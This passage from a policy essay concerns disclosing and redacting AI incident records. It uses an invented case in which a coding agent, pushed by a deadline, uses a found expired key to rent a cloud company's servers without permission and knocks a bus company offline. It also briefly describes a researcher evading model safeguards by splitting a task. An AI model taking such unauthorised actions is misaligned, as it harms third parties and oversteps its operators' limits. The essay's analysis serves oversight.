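All of these arrangements depend on somebody having time to fix the flaw during the quiet period. In 2026 that became much harder. The number of flaws publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July monthly update. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June alone, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April.

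Repairs haven't kept up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, many of them volunteers, and about one in eight had been patched. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the flood of AI-prompted patches has peaked. That would help, but a shorter deadline is still hard for a volunteer with a long queue to meet. When a project can't keep up, the deadline no longer motivates repairs, and attackers get the details when it passes.

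Some of the new reports are also false. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, describes 55 CVE records from a single source. The security company JFrog found that 54 of them were AI fabrications, yet they reached the US government's vulnerability database. The staff of an AI incident file that accepts reports from the public should expect false ones too, and will need time to check reports before redacting them.

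Gold Eagle is a US federal programme to coordinate the response to software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising its vulnerability database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that the whole system around CVE numbers needs structural change.

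### When there is no fix

Some flaws can't be fixed by the deadline. Project Zero gave chipmakers 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws. It now allows an exception only where publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale and a delay would help prevent it, and it records each exception publicly. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

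Other flaws will never be fixed because the company has stopped supporting the product. The CVE rules still encourage organisations to give these flaws a number, and require the tag "unsupported-when-assigned" on records that cover only abandoned products. Anyone who sees the tag knows not to wait for a patch, so the owner of an old office router, for example, can unplug it and buy another.

The owner of the router wants to be safe and will act on a warning. The developer of an open-weight AI model can't repair existing copies either, but someone who wants to use one to plan a poisoning likes it the way it is, so telling them to switch to a newer version would achieve nothing. Publishing the method would also teach more people how to do it.

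Waiting 90 days doesn't help either, because the method will work just as well afterward. A regulator could instead publish the parts that help possible targets and their suppliers. If a model gave someone a working plan to order dangerous DNA in small pieces, the companies that make DNA would need to know which pattern of orders to look for, and the public could learn that the model had helped with a biological weapon. The regulator could keep the steps secret for as long as they remained dangerous.

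Withholding an attack method might not help for very long, because other people may find it independently, as they do with software flaws. Secrecy then mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. Officials should review the decision to withhold it every year or so, and release the method once it is widely known or the targets have protected themselves.

### Which method for which AI detail

| Detail in an AI incident | Closest precedent | What the public might see |
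| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in the software around a model | CVE record with a deadline | The product and type of flaw, then the details after a fix or the deadline |
| A prompt that gets past the safeguards of a model the developer still controls | Disclosure deadline | The general method after the developer has blocked it; the exact words only if tests show they have stopped working |
| A dangerous use of a released open model | NRC-style withholding | That it happened, how to defend against it, and the reason for hiding the steps |
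| Results showing how easily each model can be misused | Reading room | A summary for everyone, and supervised access without copies for people who need more |
| A failure inside a developer's own network | The IAEA and NEA digest | Lessons from many cases, without company names |
| The seriousness of any incident | INES | A level, with a note when it changes |

The second row is the hardest to get right. A company that runs its own model can update the safeguards for every user at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of people to install a patch. But it can rarely be sure that a blocked prompt will stay blocked. Someone can also paste a published prompt into a chat window and use it immediately without understanding it, whereas most of Project Zero's reports contain only part of what an attacker needs.

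This makes it reasonable to withhold the exact wording for longer than the details of a software flaw. A regulator could still publish the developer's name, the date, the harm and the general kind of failure while engineers are working on the safeguard, because those details don't tell anyone how to repeat the incident.

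## Removing sensitive details from an AI incident record: a worked example

The record below and its companies, people and products are invented. In it, an AI agent breaks into a cloud company's systems, and the agent's developer, Tarnbrook AI, reports the event to an imaginary American registry that covers eight frontier developers. Developers must report a wider range of incidents to this registry than under California or New York law, which would probably not cover a break-in that injured nobody.

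| Field | Full record (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Date | 11 May 2027, 02:14 to 08:20 |
| Developer | Tarnbrook AI, Denver |
| Model | Brook 4, unreleased |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10^26 operations |
| Internal use | Yes, as a coding agent for Tarnbrook's staff |
| Trigger | An engineer told the agent to finish a large software test by morning |
| Affected party | Pellworth Hosting, a small cloud company in Ohio, and a bus company that couldn't sell tickets online for six hours |
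| Transcript | 212 pages of the agent's reasoning and commands, including an access key |
| Flaw | Pellworth's account software accepted expired keys if a request used an old format |
| Cause | The agent found a former contractor's expired key in a log file. Staff had set a deadline but no spending limit, and the alert went to a manager on leave |
| Fix | The software's maker released a patch on 2 June. Tarnbrook's agents now need a person's approval to rent servers |
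| Staff | Names of the engineer, the manager and the contractor |

The agent used the key to rent most of Pellworth's spare servers, which left the bus company's website without enough capacity on a busy morning.

### Three versions of the record

| Field | Regulator | Vetted researchers | Public draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Exact | May 2027 | April to June 2027 |
| Developer | Tarnbrook AI | "Developer F" | "A registered developer" |
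| Model | Brook 4 | "Model F2", unreleased | "An unreleased model" |
| Training compute | Exact | 1 to 5 × 10^26 | Nothing |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger | Full | Full | "Staff gave the agent a deadline" |
| Affected party | Both names | A small cloud company and a bus company | "A cloud company; a bus company lost online sales for six hours" |
| Transcript | Full, without the key | Supervised reading, without the key, names or attack commands | Nothing |
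| Flaw | Full | The product and the type of flaw | "A flaw in account software, since fixed" |
| Cause | Full | Full | Full, in plain words |
| Fix | Full | Full | The approval rule and the existence of a patch |
| Staff | Job titles | Nothing | Nothing |

The regulator loses very little useful information. Tarnbrook deletes the access key before filing, since inspectors don't need it and a thief could use it. Tarnbrook also withholds staff names and gives only job titles. An inspector can ask for the names, but might not notice from job titles alone that the same manager has missed alerts in three incidents. Giving each person the same code in every report would solve this.

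Researchers mainly want to find patterns across incidents, so they get codes for the developer and the model that stay the same in every record. With these they can see whether Developer F keeps making the same mistake. But a researcher who works out who F is from one incident can then identify it in all the others. Rounding the date to a month still lets researchers compare incidents with model releases, but they can't match this one to a particular outage. Rounding the compute figure protects a trade secret but makes it harder to study whether larger models misbehave more often. Without the attack commands, researchers can't reproduce the break-in, though they can still read how the agent decided to use the key. Removing Pellworth's name protects a victim that didn't choose to be in the file. It also means researchers can't ask Pellworth for its own logs, which are the only independent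 check on Tarnbrook's account.

The public draft leaves out much more. It omits the exact task, which might hint at what Tarnbrook is building, so readers can't judge whether an ordinary instruction caused the trouble. It omits the compute figure because someone could match it to published estimates for particular models. It also omits the flaw's CVE number, because a CVE record can credit whoever reported the flaw, and that might be Tarnbrook. Hosting companies can still find the patch through the CVE list, but they won't learn that an AI agent has already exploited the flaw. The transcript is the biggest loss, because without it readers have to trust the registry's summary of what the agent did.

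The published record describes the cause almost in full, because the description contains no trade secret and another developer could use it right away to search its own log files for old keys.

### How many developers fit the description

The public draft does not name Tarnbrook, but readers can compare it with the public list of developers. A common measure of the remaining protection is k-anonymity, where k is the number of organisations that fit the record. Small details can shrink k quickly. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist who helped develop k-anonymity, that zip code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans.

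Suppose a curious reader goes through the draft with the register open:

| Detail in the draft | What the reader finds elsewhere | Developers left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A registered developer | The public register | 8 |
| April to June 2027 | Two of the eight registered only in September | 6 |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Three of the six say in their safety frameworks that staff work with unreleased models | 3 |
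| A bus company lost online sales for six hours | An Ohio newspaper story in which Pellworth blames "an AI firm in Denver" | 1 |

The shortlist of three isn't certain, because other developers may use unreleased models without saying so. The newspaper story removes most of the doubt.

Sensitive details are easier to protect in survey statistics, because a reader usually can't be sure that a particular business took part. The UK's Government Analysis Function, which advises government statisticians, calls it "response knowledge" when a reader does know, and everyone has this knowledge when the register of developers is public.

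The registry's staff can fix the draft by making it less specific. If they write only that another business lost service, the reader can't confidently match the newspaper story, and k goes back to three. Giving the year instead of the quarter makes one of the late registrants a possible match again, because it also uses unreleased models, so k rises to four. Removing the internal-use field as well would raise k to eight. But that would hide that Tarnbrook used the model only internally, so it seems better to keep the field and accept a k of four. Readers then won't learn the quarter or that the incident affected bus passengers.

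Having four possible companies also protects the one involved less than it might seem. Each of the other three knows the incident wasn't its own, so it can narrow the candidates to three, and two of them could narrow the candidates to two by sharing what they know. All three also come under suspicion for something they didn't do.

Details that don't look like identifiers can still reveal a company's identity. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) show the opening of an earnings call without the company's name. They say most human analysts would struggle to identify the company, but many language models can tell that it is the chipmaker AMD from the combination of "Financial Analyst Day", 6 May and New York.

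### When two totals reveal one incident

The registry could publish totals instead of individual records, as California and New York plan to. Readers can still expose a single case by differencing, which means subtracting one published figure from another. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, part of a handbook on disclosure in statistics, warns that a cell can in effect become "a population of 1 through subtraction".

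Suppose eight large developers operate in both states, while a ninth, called Fellgate, operates only in California and so isn't on New York's list. The two states then publish these invented totals for 2027:

| | California | New York | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Incidents involving internal use | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the eight companies reported the same incidents to both states, the extra incident was Fellgate's and involved a model the company was using internally. Officials in each state could have checked their own summary carefully and found nothing wrong, because readers need both summaries to link the incident to Fellgate.

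The subtraction can also lead readers to the wrong company. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, so an incident in late December 2027 might count toward New York's 2027 total but California's 2028 total. Readers comparing the 2028 totals could then blame Fellgate for California's extra incident.

The two states could compare their drafts before publishing. They could also round every total to the nearest five, which would turn both 4 and 5 into 5. But rounding would also hide a rise from 3 incidents to 7.

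### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy is a more exact way to blur a total. Officials add random noise to the true figure. A number called epsilon limits how much the published result can reveal about one protected unit, such as a report or a company. If epsilon is 1, adding or removing that unit can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but requires more noise.

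For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has this standard deviation:

√2 × (the most that one unit can change the count) ÷ epsilon

Suppose the true count is 4 and epsilon is 1. To hide whether any one report is in the file, the noise has to mask a change of 1, so its standard deviation is about 1.4. The published figure would fall between 1 and 7 about 95% of the time. A reader could tell that there were a few incidents rather than dozens, but probably couldn't tell whether they had become more common since the previous year. If both states added this noise, the subtraction would also be unreliable, because the true gap between their totals is 1 and the published gap would have a standard deviation of 2.

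Hiding a developer takes far more noise. If one company could have filed up to 10 reports, the noise has to cover a change of 10, which raises its standard deviation to about 14. With a true count of 4, the noisy count would be below zero about a third of the time. Officials could bring the standard deviation back down to 1.4 by setting epsilon to 10, but then a developer's reports could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, which would leave the developer with almost no guaranteed protection.

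A summary that promises only "differential privacy" could therefore mean either thing. *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* is the privacy vendor Captain Compliance's summary of the federal *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It says that protecting single events can be surprisingly weak for someone with many events in the data, such as a person who often buys lattes. It recommends protecting everything a person contributed and publishing the settings.

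With only eight companies, any one of them can account for much of the total, so the noise that differential privacy adds to hide a company would also hide the total. The method would work better for a database of thousands of people, such as a large file of complaints from the public.

### What language models can work out

The curious reader needed patience and a local newspaper. Language models with web search can do the same kind of work cheaply, and researchers have been measuring how well they do it.

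In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists, picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and had an AI agent search the web for those publications. The agent linked six interviews to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

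Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. They gave the agent a description of each person with the direct identifiers removed. It correctly named 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link to their own profiles aren't trying hard to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who are.

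The largest of these tests, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), used 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. It tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training, so taking the record off the internet afterwards might not help.

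Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already cracked. Software that masks names and similar details reduced the models' average success from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. However, false details are a poor choice for an incident file, because other companies are supposed to act on its contents.

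Rewriting only the identifying passages worked best. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent could identify. After ordinary name masking, three attacking models still identified 26 to 40 of them. After a system found and rewrote the passages with identifying clues, the models identified between 0 and 7, and the interviews kept roughly three-quarters of the information a researcher might want. The same group did much of this work, so it would be good to see others repeat it.

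All of these experiments were about people. The closest test for companies is *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), which masked company names, people, dates and price moves in news about large American firms, then asked models to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same industry. Commercial models succeeded 62% to 74% of the time and an open-weight model 32%, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company gets. The models came out after the news did, so some may have seen the stories in training, but the same will be true of AI incidents that reach the press. A reader of the repaired Tarnbrook record would also have to choose among four companies.

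Numbers alone seem safer to publish than narrative. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested AI trading agents on market data with stock names and dates removed. Ten attacking models recovered both the stock and the date in at most 1.5% of cases. The comparison is imperfect, because recovering both is harder than recovering the company alone, but it suggests that a registry should prefer fields with a few fixed answers, such as "unauthorised use of a password", to a paragraph of narrative.

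But removing context also makes a text harder to understand. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict credit downgrades from earnings calls, and its predictions were less accurate when the calls were anonymised. Nearly 60% of the loss in accuracy came from passages that the model still cited but judged differently. In their example, a layoff of 10,000 people can be a sign of trouble at a failing shop chain but of good management at a rich technology company. Similarly, an alert that goes to a manager on leave, as in the Tarnbrook record, might be bad luck at a firm of 30 people but suggests a failure to plan for holidays at a firm of 3,000.

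### Why a transcript can give away the model

Masking names in the 212-page transcript wouldn't make it anonymous, because models have recognisable writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and still more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the text.

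Even a bare log of actions may be enough to identify a model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of web-browsing agents built on 14 models. A classifier recognised the most distinctive model with a score of 96%. The classifier did little better than chance when the same models ran in different agent software, but training it on both kinds of software restored much of its accuracy.

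Disguising a model can make some of these methods less accurate. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told five open-weight models to pose as GPT-4o, and a classifier based on writing style then identified the true model only 29.6% of the time. The researchers reached 96% by sending the agents awkward inputs and watching how the agents repaired their errors, which someone reading an old transcript can't do.

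An unreleased model like Brook 4 has some extra protection, because outsiders have no samples of its writing to train a classifier on. That protection ends when Tarnbrook releases the model. Anyone who kept a copy of the transcript could then test whether Brook 4 wrote it, which is a good reason to let researchers read transcripts only in a supervised room.

### Black boxes that hide nothing

Officials sometimes identify the right text to remove but don't actually delete it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department released files on Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, with black boxes over some passages. Readers found they could copy the hidden text from certain documents and paste it into a word processor. Reporters easily recovered some of it the same way, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*.

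Companies make the same mistake. Redactable, which sells redaction software, describes how Meta's lawyers exposed confidential business information about rivals, including Apple, by only covering the text in documents for the company's antitrust trial. A legal blog at the University of Richmond explains that digital redaction usually fails this way, because the text stays in the file underneath the box.

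A registry can avoid the problem by having its software build each public record as a new file and copy in only the fields that staff have approved, instead of covering details up. The access key and the manager's name would then never be in the file. Staff should still open the finished file, select all the text and search it for the names they meant to remove. This takes a few minutes and would have caught both mistakes.

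### Checks before release

Someone outside the office should compare the full record with the public draft. This reader needs a security clearance and must have no stake in the outcome, which rules out people at competing developers. They should look both for details that still need to be removed and for removed details that could safely be restored.

The next step is to try to recover the removed details from the draft. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends a "motivated intruder" test. The tester acts as a reasonably competent person who can use the internet, libraries and AI chatbots, and who may phone people to ask questions. The guidance mentions investigative journalists and industrial spies as possible intruders. UK data protection law covers information about people, but the test works equally well for companies.

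For the Tarnbrook draft, the tester would get the public version, the register and a search agent, and would have to name a developer and give the evidence. A correct name alone proves little, since a blind guess among eight developers is right one time in eight. If the tester names the right developer for five out of ten records, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Confident wrong answers matter too, because a newspaper might print one.

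A registry that runs this test with a commercial model might send an unpublished incident to the company that caused it, or to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the registry's own computers avoids this, and two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's tests were open-weight. Staff also shouldn't count a model's refusal to name someone as a pass. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches had turned up the right person's name in 62% of the interviews.

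Staff should then log each removal, with the reason and the date when it expires. The log for this record might look like this:

| Missing from the public version | Reason | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff names | Privacy | Never |
| Attack steps | Security | 90 days after the patch |
| Developer's name | Confidential report | Review after two years |
| Exact date, affected companies | Would identify the developer | Same day as the developer's name, if the affected companies agree |
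| Model name and compute | Trade secret | After both the model's release and the naming of the developer |

The registry should publish most of this log, so that readers know what is missing. It has to word the entries carefully, because an entry like "name of the bus company" would reveal what the staff had just blurred. The expiry dates also depend on one another. If the registry published the compute figure when Brook 4 came out, readers could use it to identify Tarnbrook, so the registry has to withhold the figure until the name can be published.

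Passing the test once doesn't make later releases safe. The ICO describes an authority that gave a researcher statistics about a programme three years in a row, then refused the fourth request. By then fewer people were taking part, a high-profile event had given others a reason to identify them, and the press had published more about the programme. The same changes could easily happen with AI incidents. The authority could stop releasing new figures, but the ICO warns that it is almost impossible to take back what is already public. Staff should therefore test against information likely to come out soon, such as a lawsuit or a company's blog post, as well as what is public today.

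### Naming the developer or describing the failure

The registry could still publish a very different entry from the repaired draft. It could name Tarnbrook and say less about what went wrong, or hide Tarnbrook and say more:

| Named entry | Anonymous entry |
| --- | --- |
| On 11 May 2027, an unreleased model at Tarnbrook AI rented servers from a cloud company without permission. A bus company couldn't sell tickets online for six hours. Tarnbrook now requires a person to approve such rentals. | In 2027, a developer's coding agent found an expired key in a log file and used it to rent servers. Its instructions included a deadline but no spending limit. The alert went to a manager on leave. |

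A hospital deciding whether to buy from Tarnbrook needs the entry that names the company, but an engineer at another developer learns more from the anonymous entry. The engineer can use it to check for old keys and missing spending limits without knowing whose agent was involved.

Unlike a named entry, the anonymous entry works only if readers can't identify the company. The details fit at most four companies, and one more news story could reveal that the entry is about Tarnbrook. Readers would then have the name along with the embarrassing details, and Tarnbrook would probably write a shorter report next time.

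The best argument against naming companies is that they may leave out details before the registry sees the report. If Tarnbrook knows its name will be public, it may write that "staff did not respond in time" and omit the manager's holiday. Neither an outside reader nor an intruder test can find details the company never wrote down. An inspector could demand them, but would first have to suspect that they existed.

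For this incident, naming Tarnbrook seems right. Pellworth and the bus company already know about the outage, a newspaper has reported it, and the people affected may want compensation. Hiding the name would give Tarnbrook little protection, so it probably wouldn't encourage much candour. The registry could still withhold the attack steps until hosting companies have had time to install the patch.

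If a colleague had stopped the agent before it used the key, no victim would need the name, and probably nobody outside Tarnbrook could reveal it. The anonymous entry would then be more useful, and it would be even safer in a digest with several other companies' near misses.

A rule like this should depend on whether the agent affected an outsider, regardless of whether the outsider has noticed. Otherwise a developer could stay anonymous by not telling its victims.

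If the registry published both entries for the same incident at the same time, readers could easily connect them, because both mention an agent renting servers without permission. It could publish the named entry now and save the technical account for a later digest, when it would have other companies' cases to mix in. A few readers would probably still recognise Tarnbrook's.
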